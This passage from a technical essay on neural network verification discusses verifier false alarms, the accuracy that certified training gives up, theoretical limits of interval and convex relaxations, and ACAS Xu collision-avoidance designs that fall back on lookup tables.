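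*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports both verifier and attack results for two types of network. The first type underwent *certified training*, which optimizes a network for properties that a relaxation can prove. The second underwent *adversarial training*, which uses altered images that fool the network, labeled with the correct answers. The verifier used branch and bound with up to 600 seconds per image, and the attack was AutoAttack, a standard collection of search methods.

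| Images and perturbation | Certified training: survive attack | Certified training: proved | Adversarial training: survive attack | Adversarial training: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.62% | 64.43% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.40% | 35.05% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.30% | 27.61% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 18.35% | 14.12% | 25.34% | 0.0% |

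For the networks with certified training, the gap is at most about six percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the verifier missed at most 9% of the robust cases at 2/255 and at most 4% at 8/255.

The first adversarially trained network withstands the attack on 73% of images, more than its certified counterpart, but the verifier can prove it robust on almost none of them. The true share of images on which it is robust could be anywhere between about 1% and 73%. It is probably much closer to 73%, because AutoAttack is a strong test, but nobody has shown this. An authority that demands proof would reject this network and accept the certified one, even if the rejected network is more robust.

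The last column covers only the first 500 test images, because branch and bound takes so much computation on these networks, while the attack results cover the whole test set. This difference in samples could explain a gap of a few points, but 72 points is far too large a gap to be a sampling effect.

A complete verifier removes most or all false alarms on networks that are small or were trained to be easy to verify, but on an ordinary image classifier it can time out in almost every case.

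### More time, other tools and early stopping

Giving the verifier more time helps surprisingly little. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used α,β-CROWN to compare training methods by the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy each could reach. Cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 left those best combinations unchanged. For one training method at 2/255, the cut reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. Evidently, α,β-CROWN settled most of the cases it could settle early in the run.

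They also warn that shorter limits may favour smaller networks. This matters for the two CIFAR-10 networks whose ranking could reverse, because the wider one had more than twice as many timeouts. Ten times as much computing might change some of its 14.33% to "proved", although the results from shorter limits suggest the gain would be small.

Changing the verifier can matter much more. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) compares three complete verifiers on the same 960 robustness questions about a small digit classifier, with a limit of 600 seconds each. α,β-CROWN settled 868, VeriNet 580 and Oval 430. An applicant using Oval would have had 530 inconclusive results, at least 438 of which α,β-CROWN could have settled. These counts include refutations as well as proofs, so they don't give the number of false alarms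 directly. On a larger convolutional network for the same digits, the results were much closer, with each tool settling between 842 and 918 of 929 questions.

Kaulen, König and Hoos focused mainly on runs that will not finish in time, and trained a classifier to detect them while they are still running. Every ten seconds, the classifier uses features such as the number of undecided ReLUs, the current bounds, the search depth and the share of branches already settled. If it predicts with more than 99% confidence that the run won't finish within its 600-second limit, it stops the run and records "unknown".

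Across the three verifiers and eleven sets of problems, the classifier caught 84% of the timeouts on average and wrongly flagged 5% of the solvable cases that were still running at the first check. Total running time fell by 64% on average. For α,β-CROWN alone, the published figures add up to a drop from 326 to 71 hours on graphics processors, with 17 of 5,785 answers lost. Ten of the 17 came from one small network on which timeouts were so rare that the classifier had few examples to learn from. Kaulen, König and Hoos obtained these results by replaying recorded runs, so a live system might save slightly less time.

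A researcher measuring a network's certified accuracy can accept losing 0.3% of the answers, but an applicant can't accept that loss as easily, because any of the 17 could be the one proof it needs. Early stopping can still help an applicant decide where to use its computing time. It can stop runs that look hopeless after a minute, give those properties to another verifier or split their input regions, and return to the original run only if everything else fails. The prediction concerns the verifier's progress and isn't evidence that the network is unsafe.

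### When the property is at fault

Some rejections are unjustified even though the verifier's result is correct. The verifier has found a valid counterexample to the property, but an expert who looked at the counterexample would see nothing wrong. These cases are not false alarms in the sense used so far, because the property is false and no verifier could have proved it.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often a verifier rejects a network that is in fact safe. They ran α,β-CROWN on networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and it returned altered images that the networks classified differently from the originals. For some of these images, the new classification was reasonable. For example, one altered 0 also looked like a 6, and the network classified it as a 6.

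The researchers examined all the counterexamples for two of the networks by eye. They judged 79 of 695 to be harmless for the digit network, or 11.4%, and 35 of 615 for the CIFAR-10 network, or 5.7%. (The paper gives 12.86% for the digit network, which doesn't match its counts.) They suggest that the rate is higher for digits because a handwritten digit can more easily resemble two classes at once. Other people might judge some of the counterexamples differently.

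If the property is too strict, a complete verifier can't help and may make the problem more visible, because it turns some "unknown" results into counterexamples that nobody considers faults. The applicant can at least show the authority one of these images when arguing that the property is too strict.

Afzal and colleagues loosened the property. They used nine other classifiers to label each original digit and accepted any answer from the network that matched the label from at least three of them. When they reran α,β-CROWN on the same network, the share of counterexamples they judged harmless fell to 3.2%.

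But the number of proofs rose only from 294 to 307, and the number of images with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682. For most of the digits with a harmless counterexample, the verifier must have found another one that also broke the looser property. An applicant who shows that one counterexample is harmless therefore hasn't ruled out a real mistake on another input in the same region.

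## What designers give up to obtain a proof

When a verifier can't prove a property of the best available design, the designer can weaken the design until the verifier can prove the property. The result is a *conservative design*, a component that is weaker, smaller or narrower in use than the property itself requires.

The loss is easy to calculate for the two-neuron network. Suppose the designer wants to multiply its output by as large a factor $k$ as possible while keeping the result at or below 0.6. As before, branch and bound can prove that the result stays within this limit for $k$ up to 1.2, but the triangle relaxation can prove it only up to 0.8. Interval arithmetic can prove it only for an even smaller range of $k$.

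| Verifier | Largest provable $k$ | True peak | Permitted output left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.3 | one half |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.8 | 0.4 | one third |
| Branch and bound | 1.2 | 0.6 | none |

If a verifier's bound is $r$ times the true maximum, scaling leaves the designer with $1/r$ of the permitted output. Scaling also reduces outputs that were never close to the limit. At $x = 0.25$, the output can be 0.3 with branch and bound but only 0.2 with the triangle relaxation. If the output sets how hard a vehicle steers back towards its lane, every correction is a third weaker than it could safely be.

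### Smaller regions, weaker properties and simpler networks

In control problems, designers often lose part of the input region. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) train networks to identify a *feasible region*, the set of starting states from which a controller can keep a system within its safety limits indefinitely. A verifier looks for states that the network has wrongly included, and further training removes them. The easiest way to remove them can be to shrink the region, and in some of their experiments the region disappeared. An empty region satisfies the property being verified, but it is useless because it leaves the controller with no permitted starting states.

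Their remedy relies on the fact that a state is feasible if it is within the safety limits and the controller moves it into the feasible region in one step. They add a penalty to the training whenever the network leaves such a state out of the region.

Yang and colleagues also simplify the network. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and their exact verification method slows down as the number of pieces grows. Verifying even a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours. They therefore penalise the network in training when its ReLUs change phase between neighbouring states, which reduces the number of pieces but also restricts the functions the network can learn.

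A designer can simplify a network and still not get a useful proof. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a network built to find the centre of a Lego road for a small robot car. To keep the network small enough to verify, the researchers reduced the camera images from 224×224 pixels in colour to 112×112 in grey, which cut the number of inputs to a twelfth. They wanted to prove that small changes to an image move the predicted centre only slightly. One verifier, ERAN, returned "unknown" after five seconds. Two others could not handle some of the network's operations, and a fourth stopped with an error.

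A fifth tool did compute bounds on the output. When each pixel could change by 0.001 on a normalised scale, the bounds allowed the horizontal position of the road's centre to be anywhere from 9 to 107 in an image 112 pixels wide. With changes of 0.01, they allowed any position in the image. The designers could have weakened the property until it fitted these bounds, but the result would have been too imprecise for steering. Bukhari and colleagues take the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, though a loose relaxation could also produce them.

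### Training a network to suit the verifier

Designers can use certified training instead of simplifying a network by hand. It optimizes the network so that its properties are easier to prove. The most successful methods rely on interval arithmetic, the crudest relaxation.

1. Take a training image and the box of all permitted alterations to it. The box has a centre $c$, which is the image, and a half-width $r$, which is the largest permitted change to each pixel.
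2. Carry the box through the network. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns the centre into $Wc + b$ and the half-width into $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with all minus signs removed. A ReLU then applies to the two ends of each interval.
3. From the final intervals, work out the smallest lead that the correct class could have over each of the others.
4. Calculate the *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, as if the network had actually produced these worst-case leads. The loss is low only if interval arithmetic proves the image robust or comes close.
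5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, and go on to the next images.

Training usually starts with boxes of zero width and widens them gradually, because starting at full width makes an untrained network's intervals so wide that training becomes unstable.

The two-neuron network shows why this method reduces accuracy. Its output is $y = a h_1 - b h_2$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. Since $h_1$ is at most 1 and $h_2$ is at least 0, the interval bound on $y$ is $a$, whatever the value of $b$. If training can adjust only these two weights, it must cut $a$ to 0.6 to prove that $y$ is at most 0.6. The true peak then falls to 0.3, and the output at $x = 1$ falls from 0 to −0.4. The second neuron was already lowering the output, but the interval bound doesn't include that effect.

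Tighter relaxations do not reliably solve this problem. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) note in *CTBENCH*, a comparison of certified training methods, that tighter relaxations often produce worse networks. Earlier researchers attributed this to a loss that changes abruptly as the weights change and is therefore hard to minimise.

Newer methods keep the intervals but use them less strictly. SABR runs an attack to find a nearly worst-case image within the permitted box, then passes only a small box around that image through the network. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on an attacked image. Neither method's loss is a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case loss, so a verifier must provide the proof after training.

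### What certified training costs in accuracy

Kaulen and colleagues tuned four of these methods automatically, trying 300 settings for each method on each task. The table compares the results for some of their SABR networks with Mao and colleagues' results for ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture.

| Task and perturbation | Ordinary training: correct | SABR: correct | SABR: certified accuracy | Accuracy lost (points) |
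|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.77% | 93.43% | 0.7 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 42.10% | 27.42% | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 81.96% | 64.11% | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 56.06% | 34.26% | 35.2 |

Designers give up very little accuracy to obtain a proof for handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 with the larger perturbation, the share of misclassified photographs rises from about one in eleven to almost one in two.

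These figures probably understate what designers give up. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they used separate images to choose the CIFAR-10 settings, the results were almost always worse.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from making the network robust, but most seems to come from making its robustness provable. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues obtained 88.67% accuracy with adversarial training, which aims only at robustness, and 78.82% with MTL-IBP. Adversarial training lost fewer than three points, compared with roughly 12 for MTL-IBP. Like the adversarially trained networks described earlier, this one withstood attack on more images than the MTL-IBP network, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about it.

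A complete verifier can recover some of the accuracy that designers give up to obtain a proof. Kaulen and colleagues collected published results for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. A network trained with plain intervals was correct on 66.84% of images, and relaxations proved 52.85% robust. An MTL-IBP network was correct on 80.11%, but relaxations proved only 51.35% robust. Branch and bound, a complete method, raised that to 63.24%.

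A designer who wanted the highest certified accuracy and had only relaxations would choose the first network, which misclassifies a third of the images. With branch and bound, a complete verifier, the same designer would choose the second, which misclassifies a fifth and is therefore 13 percentage points more accurate. The complete verifier makes much less difference at 8/255, where it raised the certified accuracy of an MTL-IBP network from 34.64% to 35.44%.

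Switching to another certified training method is of limited help because the methods tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues trained six digit classifiers with different methods and tested them on 10,000 images with perturbations of 0.3. For 452 images, none of the six classifiers had a proof. If the failures were independent, almost every image would have had a proof for at least one classifier.

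### Can another network compute the same function?

Scaling and certified training both change the function that the network computes. A designer might prefer to keep the function and find another network that computes it in a form that is easier to verify. For the two-neuron network, one extra ReLU is enough:

$$z = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - y)$$

The new output, $z = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - y)$, always equals $y$ because $y$ never exceeds 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds $y$ between −1 and 1, and therefore $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - y)$ between 0 and 1.5. This gives $z$ an upper bound of 0.5, which is its exact maximum. The original network had an upper bound of 1, although both networks compute the same function.

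The designer can clip the output at the limit of 0.6 without knowing the true maximum. This always allows an interval proof, because the clipping formula subtracts a non-negative amount from 0.6. With $k = 1.2$ the clip changes nothing, so the designer gets the proof without giving up a third of the output. If the original network exceeded the limit, the clip would change its output only where it was too high.

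Clipping a network's output can enforce a fixed limit on that output, but many properties are not fixed limits. Robustness requires a different answer around each image, so clipping would require the correct label. A stability property compares a system's next state with its present one. For such properties, the network needs good bounds on many regions at once.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that if the designer accepts a small error, there are networks that interval arithmetic can bound almost exactly. For any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network with the following property on every box of inputs in the set. If $f$ ranges from $l$ to $u$ on the box, the interval computed for the network lies within $[l - \delta,\; u + \delta]$ and contains $[l +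 \delta,\; u - \delta]$. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a wider class of activation functions.

A trained network is a continuous function, so the theorem applies to it. Suppose the sign of a classifier's output decides between two classes. If the output stays more than $\delta$ away from zero over a region, some other network gives the same answers there, and interval arithmetic can prove those answers. In principle, the designer can therefore keep the function almost unchanged and use the verifier that needs the least computation.

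But the theorem puts no limit on the size of the other network. The proof covers the inputs with a grid fine enough that $f$ changes by at most $\delta/2$ between neighbouring points. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a grid with only two values for each would have $2^{3072}$ points. A smaller network may exist, but finding one can be hard. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) states that translating arbitrary networks into a form suited to interval arithmetic is NP-hard.

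Mirman and colleagues also proved that the small error $\delta$ is unavoidable. In one example, three points lie on a line at −2, 0 and 2, and the middle one is in a different class from the others. The network must give the right class on every interval strictly inside the ranges from −3 to −1, −1 to 1 and 1 to 3. Interval arithmetic cannot prove all of this for any ReLU network, although even a network with one hidden layer can classify every interval correctly.

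The two theorems are compatible because the ranges touch. A continuous output must pass through zero where they meet, so it is less than $\delta$ from zero near that point. If the designer leaves a gap between the ranges, the approximation theorem applies again and a provable network exists.

That network may need more than one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating classes, and require the network to output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. They prove that, for any $\alpha$ up to 1, interval arithmetic cannot show that a network with one hidden layer gives the right class within a distance $\alpha$ of every point if there are $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points. For $\alpha = 0.5$, that is nine points. A designer limited to one hidden layer can therefore have a robust network that interval arithmetic cannot prove robust.

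Tighter relaxations have limits too. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which piecewise linear functions have a network whose bounds are exact on every box. For functions of one input, intervals are enough if the function only rises or only falls, but not for some convex functions, such as $|x|$. The triangle relaxation is also enough for all convex functions. Multi-neuron relaxations, which bound several ReLUs jointly, can handle every piecewise linear function of one input.

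With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails even for the larger of two numbers. The obvious network computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives an upper bound of

$$x_2 + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 1}{2}$$

which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, while the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box.

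Multi-neuron relaxations do not remove the need for branch and bound either. *Expressivity of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that, even with the tightest possible relaxation of each layer, every convex input region with flat sides has some ReLU network whose bound is off by an arbitrarily large amount. The same is true if the relaxation handles any fixed fraction of the layers jointly, short of all of them. A computer proof checker has verified these results.

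One of their examples shows the cause. The first part of a network produces pairs of numbers that include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). A convex relaxation has to include every point between any two points it contains, so it adds (1, 1). The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 for every pair that can occur but 0 at (1, 1). The relaxation therefore can't prove any lower bound above 0.

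Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that clipping a network's output at its exact minimum and maximum makes the bounds exact, and they contrast this with what single-neuron relaxations can do. The contrast is weaker than it looks because their result concerns one fixed region, where the same clipping makes even interval bounds exact, by the same arithmetic as for the two-neuron network. The impossibility result for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ applies only when one network must have exact bounds on every box.

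The theory doesn't show that designers must give up any useful function to obtain a proof, apart from a small error. Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude that if a designer fails to find a provable network as good as the original, either the network was too small or the training didn't find the right weights. Neither problem is easy to fix, and the figures above show how much accuracy current methods lose in practice.

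### A larger region of proved stability

Better use of verification has reduced the loss considerably for some controllers. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained neural controllers to bring simple machines to rest at a target state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. To prove that a controller does this, they train a second network alongside it, called a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state an energy-like number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the number falls by at least a fixed percentage at every step, the machine must approach the target.

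The proof covers the *region of attraction*, the set of states whose number is below a chosen threshold. For each state in the region, a verifier must show that the next state has a low enough number and stays within the range of states under study. With a larger region, the controller is guaranteed to recover from larger disturbances.

The previous best method searched for individual states that broke the condition and trained the networks on them. Shi and colleagues instead trained on bounds over whole boxes of states. The full range was far too large for useful bounds, so they split it into boxes and, during training, kept splitting any box where the relaxation couldn't prove the condition. They also trained the networks to enlarge the region of attraction. The table gives the volumes of the proved regions, and the last column gives them as shares of the range under study.

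| System | Previous method | New method | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 239.04 | 505.4 | 41% → 88% |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 187.20 | 457.9 | 33% → 79% |
| Vehicle following a path, looser steering limit | 18.27 | 20.79 | 51% → 58% |
| Vehicle following a path, tighter steering limit | 10.53 | 14.03 | 29% → 39% |
| Drone hovering in a vertical plane | 3.29 | 54.39 | 0.06% → 1.0% |

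The drone's region grew more than sixteenfold. Its state has six variables, so this is equivalent to widening the region by about 60% in each direction. Verification time also fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds when the verifier started from the boxes that training had already made.

Shi and colleagues trained new controllers, and the final proofs for both methods came from α,β-CROWN, so these gains don't measure what a complete verifier adds to a fixed controller. The earlier controllers may also have been stable well beyond their proved regions.

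The new proofs still needed branch and bound. At the end of the drone's training, relaxations alone could prove 95.6% of its 29 million boxes. The other 1.3 million or so needed more splitting, and α,β-CROWN worked through about 154 million cases to finish the proof. Without this splitting, the designers would have had to train further or settle for a smaller region.

Shi and colleagues tested only systems with up to eight variables, and they warn that verification may fail with many more. A controller that works from camera images has thousands of inputs, so these results are little evidence of how much a designer could recover there.

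### Are networks that are easy to prove better behaved?

A network that is easy to verify has to respond smoothly to small changes in its input, which could be useful in itself. If so, a conservative design would bring some benefit in return for its lower performance.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev found some evidence for this. They counted how many ReLUs change phase when an image changes within the permitted limits, since fewer changes mean a smoother response. Digit classifiers from certified training had fewer phase changes than adversarially trained ones, and both had far fewer than ordinary networks. In one comparison, interval training led to about a third as many changes as a strong adversarial method.

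The digit classifiers were also tested on 15 kinds of corruption that none of them had seen in training. Certified training usually gave better results than ordinary training, but it failed on changes in brightness. Depending on the corruption, it could make the results much better or much worse. An applicant would need to know which corruptions its product will meet before counting this as a benefit.

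Their measure also makes networks with low clean accuracy look better than they are, because it divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. This hardly matters for digits, where every network is almost always right on clean images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, the interval-trained network is right on only 48.51% of clean images. Even if corruption didn't lower that figure, an ordinary network with 91.27% clean accuracy would need to keep only 53% of its accuracy to do as well on corrupted images.

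Adversarial training also provides some smoothness, and it reduces accuracy less than certified training does. On CIFAR-10, the best adversarial method withstood more attacks than any of the certified ones. But adversarial training doesn't provide a proof, so a designer who needs one can't simply choose it.

Making networks even easier to verify doesn't reliably make them more robust. Mao, Balauca and Vechev measured how closely each network's interval bounds matched an approximation of its true output range. For small perturbations, the networks with the loosest interval bounds had the highest certified accuracy when checked by a branch-and-bound verifier. With interval arithmetic alone, a designer could not have obtained many of the proofs behind that accuracy.

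## A worked case: a collision-avoidance network backed by a lookup table

A designer can pair a network with a fallback for the inputs that lack a proof, rather than weaken the network. Researchers have worked this out in most detail for ACAS Xu, whose network replaces a table of correct answers. The table itself can serve as the fallback, so an "unknown" result requires more memory but doesn't prevent approval.

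### The table and its replacement

ACAS Xu updates its advice every second. It has five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on the other aircraft's distance, bearing and heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Engineers calculated a score for every advisory at each point on a grid of these quantities. In flight, the system finds the nearest grid point and picks the advisory with the best score.

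Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the table is too large for existing aircraft computers. The original calculation fills hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the grid where the scores vary smoothly makes the table 180 times smaller, but it still takes up over 2 GB, with 600 million numbers for 120 million grid points. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted a replacement that would run on existing ones. A size below 120 MB would be enough. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table at more than 6% of the grid points. A neural network of 2.4 MB differed at 2.02%.

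The network's advisory can differ from the table's without being worse. Julian and colleagues later split the network into 45 smaller ones to make it faster, and simulated 10 million encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.01451% with the final networks and 0.01472% with the table, although the networks reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often. The researchers think the networks sometimes do better because their output changes smoothly between grid points, while the table's output jumps.

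The average error can also hide large errors where they matter most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks with the system's tables. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the points where the table gives "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of those where it gives a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% for turns. Part of the gap between the two results may come from the tables, because the 2026 tables have about 450 million points, nearly four times as many as the earlier one, and the networks probably learned from an older version.

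### Proving agreement one box at a time

The hybrid design comes from *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021). It uses the network wherever a verifier has proved that the network agrees with the table, and the table everywhere else. In the presentation *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (2022), Pagetti, one of the designers, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because the right answers are already known. Most learned components have no such table to fall back on.

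The grid lines divide the input space into boxes. If three inputs vary, each box has eight corners, and the table gives an advisory for each corner. The verifier must prove that every advisory the network can give inside the box is one that the table gives at one of the box's corners. Suppose the table gives "clear of conflict" at six corners and "weak left" at the other two. The network may then give either advisory anywhere in the box, but if it gives "strong left" at even one point, the property is false.

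About 87% of the boxes have the same advisory at every corner, so a proof for one of them shows that the network gives that advisory everywhere in the box. In the other 13%, where the corners differ, the network can pass even if it outputs "clear of conflict" right next to a corner where the table has a turn advisory. Damour and colleagues say that their system's outputs are guaranteed to match the table's exactly, which is too strong a claim for these mixed boxes.

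The procedure has four steps:

1. DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier, checks every box.
2. Two exact verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, work on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided.
3. The designers store every box that still has no proof, along with the table's entries for it.
4. In flight, a *check module* looks up whether the current situation falls in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table. Otherwise it uses the network.

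DeepPoly quickly proves boxes where the advisories' scores are far apart, because even loose bounds then show which advisory the network selects. It fails where the scores are close, which is mostly when ACAS Xu advises a turn. A wrong advisory would therefore be most dangerous in the boxes that need an exact verifier.

If the check module works, an "unknown" doesn't make this system less safe than the table, because the system falls back on the table. The authorities have already accepted the table as part of a published standard, but it doesn't always behave as engineers expect. Boniol and colleagues checked it against the ten properties that researchers proposed for the networks in 2017 and found that it violates four. A network could therefore pass one test, either the ten properties or agreement with the table, and fail the other.

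### How many boxes had no proof

Damour and colleagues first fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and assumed they were already at the same height. This left three varying inputs and 304,000 boxes. They argue that these speeds are usually the worst case but did not prove it, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover other speeds. They ran the procedure on the original ACAS Xu networks and on two new designs. DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes for each, and the exact verifiers then took 48 to 63 hours.

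Published accounts disagree about how many boxes remained. A box with three inputs takes 24 bytes because the system stores a four-byte lower limit and a four-byte upper limit for each input. Damour and colleagues report 974 kB of stored boxes for the original networks, which is about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the total. They report 4.1 and 4.0 kB for their new designs, or about 170 boxes each. Christensen and colleagues describe the same work but report 162 and 39 kB for the new designs, which would be 6,750 and 1,625 boxes.

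No single change of units turns one pair of figures into the other. The smaller pair fits a remark by Damour and colleagues that the boxes take up about a tenth as much memory as the networks, if the remark refers to a single network. A network with six layers of 50 neurons has about 13,300 parameters and takes up 53 kB. But the larger pair is easier to reconcile with the new networks' accuracy. These networks agree with the table at only about 95% to 96% of the grid points, so they could fail in just 170 boxes only if nearly all their errors were in mixed boxes, where the property allows more than one advisory.

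The network sizes are also puzzling. Christensen and colleagues report 122 and 218 MB for the two designs, but 45 networks of 53 kB each total only 2.4 MB.

The team has since published results for other networks. *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse, gives the share of boxes proved and the time it took. The table below leaves out one network with intermediate results.

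| Network | Fixed speeds: proved | Time | Varying speeds: proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ACAS Xu networks | 84% | 5 days | not finished | over a year |
| Adversarial training | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| Built with deel-lip | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

Deel-lip is a software library for networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as their inputs change, which makes them easier to verify. When speeds varied, using such a network reduced computing time by 26 days but left about 179,000 more boxes without a proof.

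### What an unproved box costs

With fixed speeds, storing every box takes little memory. All 304,000 boxes would take 7.3 MB, and a one-byte advisory for each corner would add at most 2.4 MB, so two or three days of exact verification saved less than 10 MB. The designers could have stopped after DeepPoly's first 15 minutes and still had a system small enough for an old computer.

The cost is much higher when the speeds vary. The table has 12 values for each speed, which makes 11 intervals for each and 121 combinations:

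$$304{,}000 \times 121 = 36{,}784{,}000 \text{ boxes}$$

There are about 36.8 million boxes. Damour and colleagues print the number as "36,784.10^6", which looks like a thousand times as many, but ANITI gives 36 million. With five inputs, each box takes 40 bytes, so storing all of them would take about 1.47 GB. Christensen and colleagues give 512 MB as the memory of a recent flight management computer. Even if the collision-avoidance system could use all of that memory, the boxes that lack a proof would fit only if they made up no more than about 35% of the total.

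Other parts of the system lower this limit. Networks of 2.4 MB make almost no difference, but with 218 MB of networks the limit falls to 20%. Storing an advisory for each of the 32 corners of a five-input box could nearly double the box's size, which would lower the limit from 35% to about 19%. The drop would be smaller in a good design, which would store corners shared by neighbouring boxes only once.

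The results from Toulouse are well within these limits. The adversarially trained network left about 2.4 million boxes without a proof, which take up 97 MB, and the deel-lip network left 2.6 million, which take up 104 MB. Both sets even fit within the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues wanted for older computers, as long as the corner advisories take up little space. The deel-lip network's 179,000 extra boxes add about 7 MB, a small increase in exchange for saving 26 days of computing.

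A weak verifier could make the system too large to fit. The relaxation-only tool described earlier failed to prove 61% of the true ACAS Xu properties in the 2026 competition. At that rate, the stored boxes would take about 900 MB, which is too much. DeepPoly should do better because a single box is far smaller than the regions in the competition.

### A better way to store the boxes

These limits depend heavily on the storage format, and storing each box by its coordinates is wasteful. According to Boniol and colleagues, ACAS Xu has five horizontal tables of 944 MB each, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers ten values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, so the part for aircraft already at the same height is a tenth of the total, or about 470 MB, including all the scores. A list of all 36.8 million boxes would take three times as much memory as this part of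 the tables. If more than a third of the boxes lacked a proof, the designers could store this part of the tables instead and leave out the networks.

Because the grid is regular, each bit's position in the list identifies its box, so one bit per box is enough to record whether that box has a proof. The whole list would take less than 5 MB.

Memory becomes a constraint again when the system has to cover all ten values. The five complete tables take 4.7 GB, and the marks for about 368 million boxes take 46 MB. With the marks and 2.4 MB of networks stored, a 512 MB computer has room for just under 10% of the tables' entries, and an older computer with 120 MB has room for only about 1.5%.

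If about 7% of the boxes lacked a proof throughout, as in Toulouse with varying speeds, the system would probably fit on the newer computer but not on the older one. Space might be tight even on the newer one, since scattered boxes can have corners at more than 7% of the grid points. But the share of boxes without a proof may fall when the aircraft are further from losing vertical separation, because the table then has fewer strong turns.

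How much a complete verifier would help depends on why those 7% have no proof. ANITI's figures don't separate boxes where the network gives a forbidden advisory from boxes that were still undecided when the verifier stopped. The only boxes a complete verifier could remove from the stored list are undecided ones where the property is true. If the network is wrong in most of the 7%, the designers need a better network.

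### Checking every grid point instead

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built a version that never produces an "unknown". They run the network at every grid point, compare its advisory with the table's, and store the points where the two differ. They don't need a verifier because the list of inputs is finite and they can test all of it.

They used two simplified open-source systems: HCAS, which gives turning advice, and VCAS, which gives advice to climb or descend. The sizes below are in mebibytes (MiB), which are about 5% larger than megabytes. The last row is a simple calculation for comparison.

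| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte per point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The guarantee covers only the grid points, whereas a box proof also covers every situation between them. Christensen and colleagues therefore round each real situation to the nearest grid point before consulting the network, so it never receives an input outside the guarantee. They say this departs from the original tables, which they describe as interpolating between points. But Julian and colleagues and Boniol and colleagues both say the original uses the nearest point. If so, the rounded system behaves just like the table, and the designers lose only the smoothness that may have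 made the networks slightly safer in simulation.

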